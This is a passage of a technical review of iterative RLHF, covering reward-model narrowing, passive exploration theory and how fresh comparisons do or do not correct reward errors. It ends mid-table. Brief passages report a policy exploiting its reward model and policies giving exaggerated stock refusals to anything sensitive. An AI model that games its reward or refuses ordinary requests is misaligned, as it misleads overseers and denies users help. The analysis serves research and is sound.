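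The expected squared difference in reward between two independently sampled responses to the same prompt is twice the reward variance. It can shrink because the reward model fails to distinguish responses that differ in quality, because the policy writes nearly the same response twice, or because the policy writes different responses of equal quality. The last two can happen even with a perfect reward model, so this measurement alone can't distinguish among the three explanations.

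The remedy that Dou and colleagues propose gives some evidence for theirs. Each training step has three parts:

1. Adjust the reward model's parameters slightly so that its scores for the current policy's responses lie further apart.
2. Calculate the usual loss on the original human comparisons with these adjusted parameters.
3. Use the resulting gradient to update the original, unadjusted parameters.

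This gives more weight to old comparisons that also help separate the new responses. If the new responses had been nearly identical, there would have been little to separate.

They used this method to run several rounds of RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without new labels. The table gives the share of 100 test prompts on which human judges preferred the resulting model to the SFT model.

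| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Harmless dialogue | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Summarisation | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

With 100 prompts, a drop of four points could easily be chance. But the win rate fell in the last round on all three tasks, and did so again when GPT-4 was the judge. The early gains suggest that the policy's responses still differed in ways the old labels could help rank. The later declines suggest that those differences had run out, although the reward model's scores in the dialogue experiments were still rising in the fourth round.

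A wider spread of scores doesn't reliably mean that a reward model is more accurate. Meta tried a training loss that required a larger score gap when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. The reward model's scores split towards the two extremes, but its overall accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%.

*BEACON* (2025) describes a method that decides for each prompt how many responses to sample, from 3 to 16, before picking a pair for DPO. The method needed fewer samples in later rounds. The policy may have been repeating itself, or it may have become reliably good, so that further samples offered little improvement.

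#### Score gap and similarity together

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured the similarity of the responses as well as the score gap. In each round of the self-rewarding training it studied, the model writes seven responses to a prompt and scores them itself, out of five. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

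Over four rounds with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold. Wang and colleagues scored the responses with a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, so changes in Llama's own judging can't explain the smaller gap. Over the same rounds, Llama's internal representations of the two responses became much more similar.

The rise in similarity makes convergence a more likely explanation than an increase in different but equally good responses. It doesn't prove convergence, because representations may also become more similar when responses share a format or tone. The five-point scale also makes the result harder to interpret, because the gap between scores must shrink as both responses approach the maximum.

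Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on what DPO can learn from such pairs. For one pair, with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the gap between the two implicit scores. The first bracket is always between 0 and 1, and is close to 0 if the policy has already learned to rank the pair correctly. The second bracket gives the direction of the update. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two responses, then

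$$\big\|\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

As the representations converge, the update shrinks towards zero if $C$ stays bounded. The inequality doesn't guarantee that $C$ stays bounded, because $C$ depends on the pair. The derivation also idealises the correspondence between texts and representations as smooth and one-to-one. Still, the result agrees with the Fisher information formula.

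To keep the two responses in each pair distinct, Wang and colleagues took the rejected response from the initial model whenever that model's worst response scored lower than the current model's worst. After four rounds, this version won 29.06% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, while ordinary self-rewarding won 19.69%. After correcting for response length, the figures were 25.73% and 19.92%.

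Their full method also uses a temporary next version of the model to look for better "chosen" responses. It reached 29.44% in two rounds of two DPO runs each. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, though, its advantage over ordinary self-rewarding was less than one point, or about three points with the length correction.

These gains are better explained by a stronger training signal with fewer mistakes than by recovered information about what the evaluator wants. When a trained model's best response is compared with a poor response from the initial model, the label is predictable, so it would add little information.

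Other experiments support this. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) trained models on three sets of 5,000 pairs. The model trained on pairs with score gaps of at least 3 scored 83.2 on one measure of instruction following, compared with 82.9 for gaps of exactly 2 and 80.9 for gaps of exactly 1. The paper attributes the difference to occasional errors by the judge, which are less likely to reverse the order of a pair with a large gap. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that pairs with small gaps trained models poorly, though none of the pairs it tried left a model worse than its starting point.

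A small gap can also be a reason to train on a pair. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with a small gap between the policy's own implicit scores, on the grounds that the policy hasn't yet learned to tell the two responses apart. The disagreement is partly about which gap to measure. The policy may have little to learn from a pair if the evaluator's scores are close, but it has a lot to learn if the evaluator's scores are far apart and its own are close.

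### Testing what the newest labels add

The most direct test is whether training on the newest labels makes the reward model better at predicting other labels from the same batch. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) contains the figures for such a test. It describes 15 successive versions of the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The comparisons date from late 2024. In static labelling, annotators judged responses at the end of an existing conversation, while in interactive labelling they chatted with the character themselves.

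Each reward model in the table trained on all the data available up to a given date. For each new batch, "before" is the accuracy of the latest reward model that hadn't trained on that batch, and "after" is the accuracy of the next reward model, which had.

| New batch | Static, before | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
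| 18 November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 29 December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

On interactive data, the older reward models' accuracy was close to chance. Training on each new batch raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points, with no clear decline in the gains over time. Accuracy on the newest batch also didn't fall from round to round, although Anthropic's results might have led one to expect that it would. If the test pairs were separate from the training pairs, the reward model learned regularities from the new labels that it had not learned from the older ones.

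The policy changed between batches, but so did the users' conversations and the product, which gained image generation after its launch. Any of these changes could have made the batches differ. The pairs also weren't purely on-policy, because the alternative responses came from a pool of models or from instructions to rewrite a response. These numbers therefore don't test Kim and colleagues' theory, in which on-policy batches become more informative from round to round.

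The new labels improved accuracy much less on old data. Over the same period, accuracy on the first batch, from September, rose only from 72.5% to 74.2% for static comparisons and from 60.8% to 64.4% for interactive ones. Nie and colleagues infer that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. This fits the view that fresh comparisons mostly improve the scoring of the kinds of response they contain.

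Another of their experiments shows that noisy labels can hide learning. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user traffic, then trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. Tested against one randomly chosen label per pair, the model's accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. A developer with only single labels would have concluded that the reward model had learned nothing from the new comparisons.

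### Measures that separate copies from good alternatives

An increase in near-ties can come from copies or from different responses of equal value. A developer can use several other measures to find the cause, and the table shows what to expect from each measure in either case.

| Measure | Near-copies | Different responses of equal value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct pairs | Low | High | Depends on what counts as distinct |
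| Agreement between labels from different evaluators | About 50% | About 50% | Doesn't separate the two cases |
| Agreement between repeated labels from the same evaluator | About 50% | Higher if individuals have stable tastes | People may remember their first answer |
| Disagreement among reward models about the score gap | Low from the start | Often high at first, then falls as labels establish the tie | Reward models can share the same error |
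| Accuracy on a fixed set of outside responses | Little improvement from new labels | May improve if the outside responses share features with the new ones | The set may omit important kinds of response |

#### Share of distinct pairs

The share of distinct pairs separates the two cases most directly. A developer samples perhaps 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 pairs, and has a person or a model count the pairs that differ in substance. The result shouldn't depend too heavily on the judge. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used one language model to score the diversity of generated stories, then repeated the test with GPT-5.4, and both judges rated the same model's stories as substantially more diverse. That supports comparisons between models or rounds, but the absolute share may vary between judges, so a developer should use the same one throughout.

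The measure also misses rare responses. If a kind of response has a probability of 1%, a sample of 16 responses will contain none of that kind 85% of the time. And even when a high share of pairs are distinct, the differences may not matter to the evaluator.

#### Repeated labels

Repeated labels show how much of a reward model's error is avoidable. Suppose that evaluators pick the more popular response in a pair with probability $p$. Two independent labels then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, while even a perfect reward model can predict a single label only with probability $p$. Averaging over many pairs gives limits on the best possible accuracy when two labels agree on a share $a$ of pairs:

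$$a \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{a-\frac12}{2}}$$

The lower limit applies if every pair is either a coin flip or completely clear, and the upper limit applies if all pairs are equally difficult.

These limits could have helped interpret Anthropic's 67% accuracy on online data. If two crowdworkers had agreed on 56% of those pairs, no reward model could have done much better than 67%. If they had agreed on 75%, the reward model would have been at least 8 points below the best achievable accuracy. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers agreed about 63% of the time on average, but that sample came from the earlier data, and the two groups may have had different preferences.

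Low agreement between evaluators can mean that two responses are nearly identical, or that some people consistently prefer one response and others prefer the other. Asking some evaluators to judge the same pair twice, with enough time in between, could distinguish these cases. People with consistent preferences would repeat their own answers even if they disagree with each other, whereas the same person's answers about near-copies are likely to vary.

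#### Disagreement among reward models

Disagreement among reward models helps show whether more labels are worth collecting. If the models disagree about the difference in reward between two distinct responses, another label could still provide information.

Developers have also used disagreement between reward models to detect a policy that is exploiting its reward model. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar average scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model.

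Meta saw a similar split in a deployed product. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version of the character models above the previous one 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, one measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%, and another barely changed. Nie and colleagues now treat such a split as a warning and try to keep these win rates below 65%.

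Agreement between the two reward models in a split-data test is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both models may share the same errors. For this reason, Bai and colleagues caution that their test isn't conclusive.

#### A fixed set of outside responses

Testing on responses the policy didn't write can expose errors that reward models share. The developer collects responses from people or other models, has evaluators compare them once, and tests every new reward model on the same pairs. Because the pairs are fixed, a change in accuracy can't come from the policy's responses getting better or more alike. The developer has to keep the pairs out of training and, ideally, get the labels from the same group of evaluators who label the rest of the data.

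Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written. It was right on 86% of them, but on three it confidently preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the misleading answers were unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which consisted only of responses written by models. Held-out pairs from the same models would probably not have revealed this weakness.

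Further rounds don't necessarily correct errors of this kind. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining a reward model on the outputs of a policy that exploits its errors can reinforce those errors. A test set of only the current policy's outputs may then miss the problem too.

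## Judging whether the model's own randomness explores enough

In an ordinary on-policy round, the evaluator compares responses sampled from the policy. Researchers call this passive exploration, because variety comes only from the policy's own randomness. Some recent proofs show that passive exploration is enough to learn what the evaluator wants, while others show that it can fail for an exponentially long time. These results hold under different conditions. Passive exploration tends to work if the KL penalty is strong, or if the first batches are large enough to correct the reward model before the policy narrows.

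### A seller who stops learning

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied an economic version of this problem. A seller chooses between two prices without knowing how demand depends on price, and can learn how well a price does only by charging it. Rothschild showed that even a seller with the best possible strategy may never find out which price is better, because trying the other price costs money now and the benefit comes later, when the seller values it less.

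*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price $p$, a customer buys with probability $1.4-0.9p$ under the steep curve and $0.8-0.3p$ under the shallow one. The most profitable price is 0.78 if the steep curve is correct and 1.33 if the shallow one is. At a price of 1, the probability of a sale is 0.5 under both curves.

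Suppose the seller always charges the price with the highest expected revenue given current beliefs, and comes to think the shallow curve has a two-thirds chance of being correct. That price is then exactly 1. Both curves predict the same sales at 1, so the sales can't change the seller's beliefs, and the seller charges 1 forever. The seller loses 6% of the achievable revenue if the shallow curve is correct and 8% if the steep one is.

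This outcome is called incomplete learning. It can happen even if the seller doesn't start with unlucky beliefs, because prices can drift towards the uninformative price as sales come in. Harrison and colleagues found that this often happens. They also proved that a seller who always avoids prices where the two curves nearly agree learns the truth exponentially fast.

Comparing two nearly identical responses is like charging a price of 1. It doesn't help distinguish between reward models, because they all predict the same even split. The analogy is imperfect because the seller charges a single price, while a language model under a KL penalty stays random and still writes other responses at some rate. Much of the recent theory is about how low that rate can fall.

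### When varied cases do the exploring

Deliberate exploration isn't always necessary. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, consider decisions such as a doctor's choice between two treatments for a stream of different patients. The doctor is greedy, which means always choosing the treatment with the best predicted outcome for the current patient. They proved that the doctor still learns about both treatments if the patients are varied enough. If $X$ is the list of a patient's characteristics, their condition, covariate diversity, is that for every direction $u$

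$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X\cdot u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\;\ge\;\lambda_0>0$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, which measures variation in the direction where patients vary least. The condition requires that if we divide the patients in two using any weighted combination of their characteristics, the patients on each side still vary in every direction. The greedy rule divides patients this way when it assigns treatments, so each treatment goes to a varied group and the estimates improve, however wrong they currently are. Regret, the total shortfall compared with perfect decisions, then grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, and no method can achieve a slower rate of growth.

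With more than two treatments, or without covariate diversity, the greedy rule succeeds only with some probability. It can fail if a treatment looks worse than the others for every patient, because nobody then receives it and its estimated effect never becomes more accurate. Still, greedy choices often work well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a later study in which the greedy rule outperformed a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

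Varied prompts could help in the way that varied patients do. Even if a model no longer compares time to a loom, it may mention looms when someone asks about weaving, and labels on those responses might correct the reward model's score for looms. But covariate diversity requires every option to look best in some cases, and a reward model may underrate a kind of response on every prompt. A patient's recovery is also informative by itself, while a preference label compares two responses, so the loom feature cancels out if both mention looms. More varied prompts therefore help only if they lead the policy to write pairs of responses that differ in the feature whose score needs correcting.

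*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for greedy learning to succeed in the long run when the set of possible reward functions is finite. When this condition holds, almost any algorithm succeeds, so greedy learning may work because the problem is easy.

### How on-policy rounds can improve coverage

The most direct case for passive exploration comes from Kim and colleagues. They measure coverage by comparing how much the features vary under the current policy π and under the target policy π*, the optimal policy for the true scores:

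$$C_{\pi\to\pi^*}=\inf\big\{C>0:\ \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(\phi)\preceq C\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(\phi)\big\}$$

A coefficient of 100 means that the target's responses have 100 times the variance of the current policy's in some direction, so a low coefficient means good coverage. The covariance used here also limits the information in a comparison.

Their argument is that on-policy rounds reinforce one another. Even a rough first estimate moves the policy closer to the target, and policies close to the target cover it better. The next batch is therefore more informative and moves the policy closer still. If $r_k$ is the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds, and each round has $n$ comparisons, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

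$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

Narrowing can still lose information under this principle, because coverage here means covering what the target policy writes. If the target seldom mentions looms, a policy can cover the target well and still produce almost no comparisons involving looms. The danger is that the policy narrows towards something other than the target.

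#### Rates for on-policy and offline data

Kim and colleagues compare on-policy DPO with offline methods, which use only comparisons of the initial policy's responses. Let $C$ be the worst coverage coefficient within the initial distance $R$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error in the policy's parameters. Offline methods need at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. On-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch of about $C$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, whichever is larger.

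For example, suppose $C$ = 10,000, $R$ = 5 and ε = 0.1. Ignoring constants, offline learning needs a million comparisons, while on-policy learning needs four rounds of 10,000. On-policy learning's advantage is larger when the acceptable error is smaller.

Both methods need roughly $C$ comparisons before their guarantees apply, and in the worst case $C$ grows exponentially with $R$. Discovering rare but valuable responses therefore remains difficult even with on-policy learning, which makes faster progress once the first batch contains enough evidence about them.

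The guarantee is much weaker when the target policy is very narrow, because the batch size must also grow in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the target policy's smallest variance in any feature direction. In the earlier metaphor example with β at 0.02, the optimal policy compares time to a thief in only one response in 50,000. If the thief had its own feature, 1/λ would be at least 50,000.

Under an additional assumption about how fast coverage improves, Kim and colleagues show that batches can shrink over the middle rounds. The first batch has to be large because coverage is poor, and the last because the final estimate must be precise. A developer with a fixed labelling budget might therefore do better with a large first batch than with equal weekly batches.

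#### What their experiments tested

To test on-policy DPO, Kim and colleagues trained a small Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as a simulated evaluator. The model improved rapidly over five rounds. An offline version, which made five passes over the first round's comparisons, stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.0% to 39.8% after the first on-policy round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third. Three passes of offline training reached 41.3%.

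These results fit the theory but don't isolate its mechanism. In the summarisation experiment, the on-policy model received new labels in every round, so it had five times as many in total. Kim and colleagues also reported quality rather than coverage. The results may reflect more informative comparisons in the later batches, or just a larger number of comparisons.

#### A sampler that doesn't rely on the policy

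To avoid depending on coverage, Kim and colleagues also propose a method based on optimal design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements give the most precise estimates. For each prompt, the method finds the distribution over responses that minimises the largest uncertainty in any response's predicted score, relative to the prompt's average. It then applies the same principle to choose how often to use each prompt. In each of two rounds, half the data come from this fixed design and half from the current policy.

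In the earlier example of the river, thief and loom metaphors with two invented features, the best design samples each metaphor a third of the time, regardless of the policy's preferences. At least a sixth of the responses then mention a loom, even if the policy has stopped writing about looms.

With $d$ features, two rounds of about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons each are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and neither $C$ nor λ appears in the requirement. The developer can prepare the fixed half before training starts. But the method needs known features and a separate calculation over all possible responses to each prompt. This calculation is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for every text a language model could write. Kim and colleagues proved the guarantee but didn't test this sampler in their experiments.

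### What greedy sampling guarantees

In preference learning, being "greedy" means treating the current reward estimates as correct and using the policy that is optimal under them, with no bonus for uncertainty. The KL penalty keeps this policy random, so it doesn't always produce the highest-scoring response.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that the regret of this method grows only logarithmically. Regret here is the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective, added up over all comparisons. Under logarithmic growth, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the bound. Their proof relies on a limit to how far the policy can move. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, every policy the method can produce satisfies

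$$e^{-1/\beta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;e^{1/\beta}$$

The KL penalty keeps a response's probability above a fixed fraction of its reference probability, however much the reward model underrates the response. The policy therefore continues to sample it, which provides new comparisons that could correct the error.

However, the regret bound weakens rapidly as β falls because it includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. Wu and colleagues ran their main simulations at β = 1 with six possible responses, where greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods that reward uncertainty. The simulations don't cover the small values of β at which the guarantee becomes weak.

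Their algorithm isn't entirely on-policy, either. It takes one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, so a policy whose outputs have narrowed doesn't have to produce both responses for an informative comparison.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves a stronger result for an easier goal. Kang considers how much quality a developer would lose by always choosing the reward model's top-ranked response. When the current policy writes both responses in each pair, the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds follow. The reward model can finish learning which response is best while training is still refining the policy's other probabilities.

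The proof assumes that the best response beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin under every reward function the model could learn. That is a strong assumption for open-ended writing, where many responses may be almost equally good. The proof's upper limit on the number of comparisons also depends heavily on β. If scores lie between −B and B, the limit contains a factor of $e^{8B/\beta}$, which is about 3,000 when B/β is 1 and more than $10^{34}$ when it is 10. Actual learning may be much faster than this worst case.

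Kang's guarantee for offline data doesn't contain that factor. When all comparisons come from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. So the guarantee for identifying the best response is better with a fixed reference policy than with an improving one. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't show that on-policy data is actually worse, but they fit the concern that concentrating on apparent winners produces less evidence about the alternatives.

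In Kang's simulations, the loss from choosing the top-ranked response fell almost to zero within 100 rounds at β of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The simulations used only six responses, each equally likely under the reference policy, so no response was rare at the start. For a language model, identifying the best response may not be enough, because a developer who samples 16 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one can't choose a response that the policy didn't generate.

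### When the best response almost never appears

Passive exploration can fail even with only two possible responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved this for a version of online DPO that collects one comparison at a time and retrains on all comparisons so far. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy that gives the better response a very small probability. There is then a substantial chance, which doesn't vanish as β falls, that every policy remains at least 1/8 of a point below the optimum for the first

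$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

comparisons. That is about 260 comparisons at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The failure occurs because the policy may never write the better response, so it happens even though all the data is on-policy. Xie and colleagues propose adding an exploration bonus to DPO to avoid it.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, restate the limit in terms of the reference policy's coverage. In the worst case, the number of labels that online DPO needs is at least of the order of

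$$\min\left\{\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\; \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and the lowest is zero. The ratio is roughly the number of responses the reference policy would have to write before a very good one appeared by chance. Foster and colleagues credit this bound to Xie and colleagues. Their own lower bound concerns computation. In their framework, even an algorithm that needs few labels must, in the worst case, sample about this many responses from the model. Better exploration can thus save labels without removing the cost of finding rare responses.

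#### A worked example

Suppose the best response has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy and is worth 1 point more than all the others, which are equally good. On average, the first 500 pairs include one that compares it with another response. The best response loses such a comparison 27% of the time, and the reward model might then wrongly score it 1 point below the rest. The table shows what happens next at two values of β.

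| Quantity | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best response, given the mistaken score | 0.037% | 0.0000045% |
| Pairs needed per comparison with another response | about 1,400 | about 11 million |
| Probability of the best response, given the correct score | 0.27% | 96% |
| Cost of the mistake in the KL-penalised objective | 0.0016 points | 0.31 points |

At β = 1, the developer still gets comparisons that could correct the mistake, and the mistake does little harm because even the target policy seldom writes the best response. At β = 0.1, the mistake does nearly 200 times as much harm, and such comparisons almost disappear. With 1,000 pairs per round, the developer would wait about 11,000 rounds for one.

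Passive exploration is poor at finding responses whose scores are too low but good at finding those whose scores are too high. If the reward model overrates a poor response, the policy writes it more often, and evaluators soon have many chances to reject it, which makes this error much easier to correct.

A larger first batch can prevent the problem. If the developer collects 5,000 pairs from the reference policy before updating, about ten of them compare the best response with another. The chance that the best response wins no more than two of those ten is less than 0.1%, so an error as large as the one in the table becomes very unlikely. But if the best response had a reference probability of one in a million, it would take 5 million pairs to get about ten such comparisons.

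The example also assumes that only direct comparisons affect the best response's score. If the best response shares features with more common responses, labels on those may correct the mistake sooner or make it worse.

### Why the proofs are compatible

All of these results become less favourable to passive exploration as β falls, including those that support it.

| Result | Source of each pair | Goal | Effect of a small β |
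|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Current policy | Match the target policy | Minimum batch size can grow exponentially |
| Wu and colleagues | Current policy and reference policy | Match the target policy | Regret bound grows exponentially |
| Kang | Current policy | Identify the best response | Limit on total loss grows exponentially |
| Xie and colleagues | Current policy | Come close to the optimal objective | Failure can last exponentially long |

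The positive results hold for a fixed β given enough data, and the negative results show how much data that can require. For scores between −B and B, the KL penalty guarantees that a response's probability never falls below its reference probability by more than a factor of $e^{2B/\beta}$. When B/β is 1, that factor is about 7, so a response that starts at 1% stays above 0.1%. When B/β is 10, the factor is about 485 million, and the guarantee is of no practical use.

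Common settings are closer to the unfavourable case. According to Kim and colleagues, β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. If the best and worst responses are 2 points apart, B is 1 and B/β is between 10 and 100. Real policies may stay much closer to the reference than these values allow, because training often stops before the optimum.

Instead of relying on the worst case, developers can take responses from the first round and calculate how much less likely the current policy is to write them, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. They should check several wordings of each kind of response, since a model may stop using one phrase but still express the same idea. If a whole kind of response has become thousands of times less likely after a handful of comparisons, passive exploration probably won't correct its score.

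Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm relies on a similar check. It begins with greedy choices and tests whether the data for each option varies enough in every direction. If not, it switches to a method that explores deliberately. A developer could monitor the feature differences between compared responses in the same way, although the test can only detect missing variation in features the reward model represents.

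The positive results also assume that the reward model can represent the evaluator's true preferences. If it can't, more comparisons of the same kinds of response don't guarantee convergence to the right policy. Kim and colleagues point out that if the evaluator is a flawed model, on-policy training converges towards that model's preferences.

### What changes if the reference policy is reset

The guarantees from Wu and colleagues, from Kang, and from Kim and colleagues' analysis of DPO all assume a fixed reference policy. If each round's policy instead becomes the reference for the next, the lower limit on a response's probability holds only within a single round, and repeated rounds can push the probability towards zero. After $K$ rounds, the factor $e^{2B/\beta}$ becomes $e^{2KB/\beta}$.

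In the worked example at β = 1, the underrated response initially appears in one informative pair out of 1,400. If the developer resets the reference each round and the mistake persists, the rate falls to about one in 74,000 after five rounds and one in 11 million after ten, which matches the rate at β = 0.1 with a fixed reference.

With 1,000 pairs per round, a fixed reference would produce about 74 comparisons involving the underrated response over 100 rounds. With resets, the expected total is only about 1.2, even over infinitely many rounds, and there is a 31% chance that no such comparison ever occurs. The policy can then stop learning permanently, like the seller who charges 1 forever.

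Kim and colleagues give a related reason not to reset the reference. Even if the scores are correct, repeated resets concentrate the policy on the highest-scoring response instead of the more varied target. They compared REBEL, which resets the reference, with a modified version that subtracts part of the preference the policy has already learned. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

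| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| Modified version | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

REBEL declined after the third round, as predicted, but by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. Both methods used the same fixed reward model throughout, so the experiment tests how resets affect quality when the scoring doesn't change. It doesn't measure how much evidence about the evaluator a developer would lose by collecting new comparisons from the narrowed policy.

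## Finding errors that the loop cannot correct by itself

Retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons doesn't remove every error. If the reward model underrates a response, the policy may stop writing it, and evaluators then never get the chance to correct its score. Evaluators often see the flaws that the reward model overrates, but those errors can also persist if the reward model is too simple to fit the evaluators' judgments, or if the policy shifts to a new flaw as soon as the developer corrects the last one.

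*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) contains an early description of the problem. It describes how features with overestimated rewards become more common in the feedback data, while those with underestimated rewards disappear from it. Errors can then accumulate, and feedback has trouble correcting them once the policy stops generating varied alternatives. Casper and colleagues classed this problem as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could address it.

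### The harmless replies that evaluators never saw

Anthropic's harmlessness data lacked some comparisons. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two responses. Bai and colleagues chose this rule to explore the model's weaknesses thoroughly.

Picking the worse response in a pair gives the developer as much information as picking the better one, because the developer can reverse the label. But the conversation then continued from the harmful response, so conversations got worse as they went on. Beyond the first turn, the data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues used the term "hostage negotiation" for such a reply, which explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it.

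At an earlier stage of the project, many of Bai and colleagues' policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The policy's scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still well within the range of the data. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness.

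More labels collected under the same rule would have done little to fill the gap, and missing data was only part of the cause. Bai and colleagues note that if evaluators consider a flat refusal the least harmful reply, a model can easily learn to refuse and then has little room to improve. Better samples wouldn't change that unless the evaluators also valued a good explanation.

Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem by weakening the pressure towards stock replies, but it didn't teach the reward model anything about sophisticated ones. To teach it about those, Bai and colleagues planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead. Early attempts produced some faulty data because crowdworkers found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply while trying to provoke harmful ones.

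The instructions to crowdworkers, not the policy's narrowing, caused this gap. But the effect on the reward model is similar, and the case shows that a developer can lose important comparisons even while collecting many new ones.

### Why the sampling policy affects the scores

A reward model's scores can depend on the policy even with unlimited comparisons. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) explain in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the single score a reward model gives each response implicitly compares that response with the others in the training data. That comparison changes if the policy changes.

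The fitting condition makes this precise. Let $P(y\succ y')$ be the share of evaluators who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and suppose the reward model can give each response any score. With unlimited data from policy π, the best-fitting scores satisfy the following equation for every response $y$ that the policy writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

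The left side is the response's predicted average win rate against the policy's responses, and the right side is its actual average win rate. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the true scores satisfy this equation under every policy, so the choice of policy doesn't matter. But if no set of scores can reproduce all the preferences, the fit favours accuracy on the pairs that the policy produces most often.

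Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer the loom metaphor to the river, 90% prefer the river to the thief, and they split evenly between the loom and the thief. No scores can reproduce all three results, because the first two imply that 93% would prefer the loom to the thief. The table shows the best fit under two policies.

| Policy | Predicted share preferring loom to river (actual: 60%) | Predicted share preferring loom to thief (actual: 50%) |
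|---|---|---|
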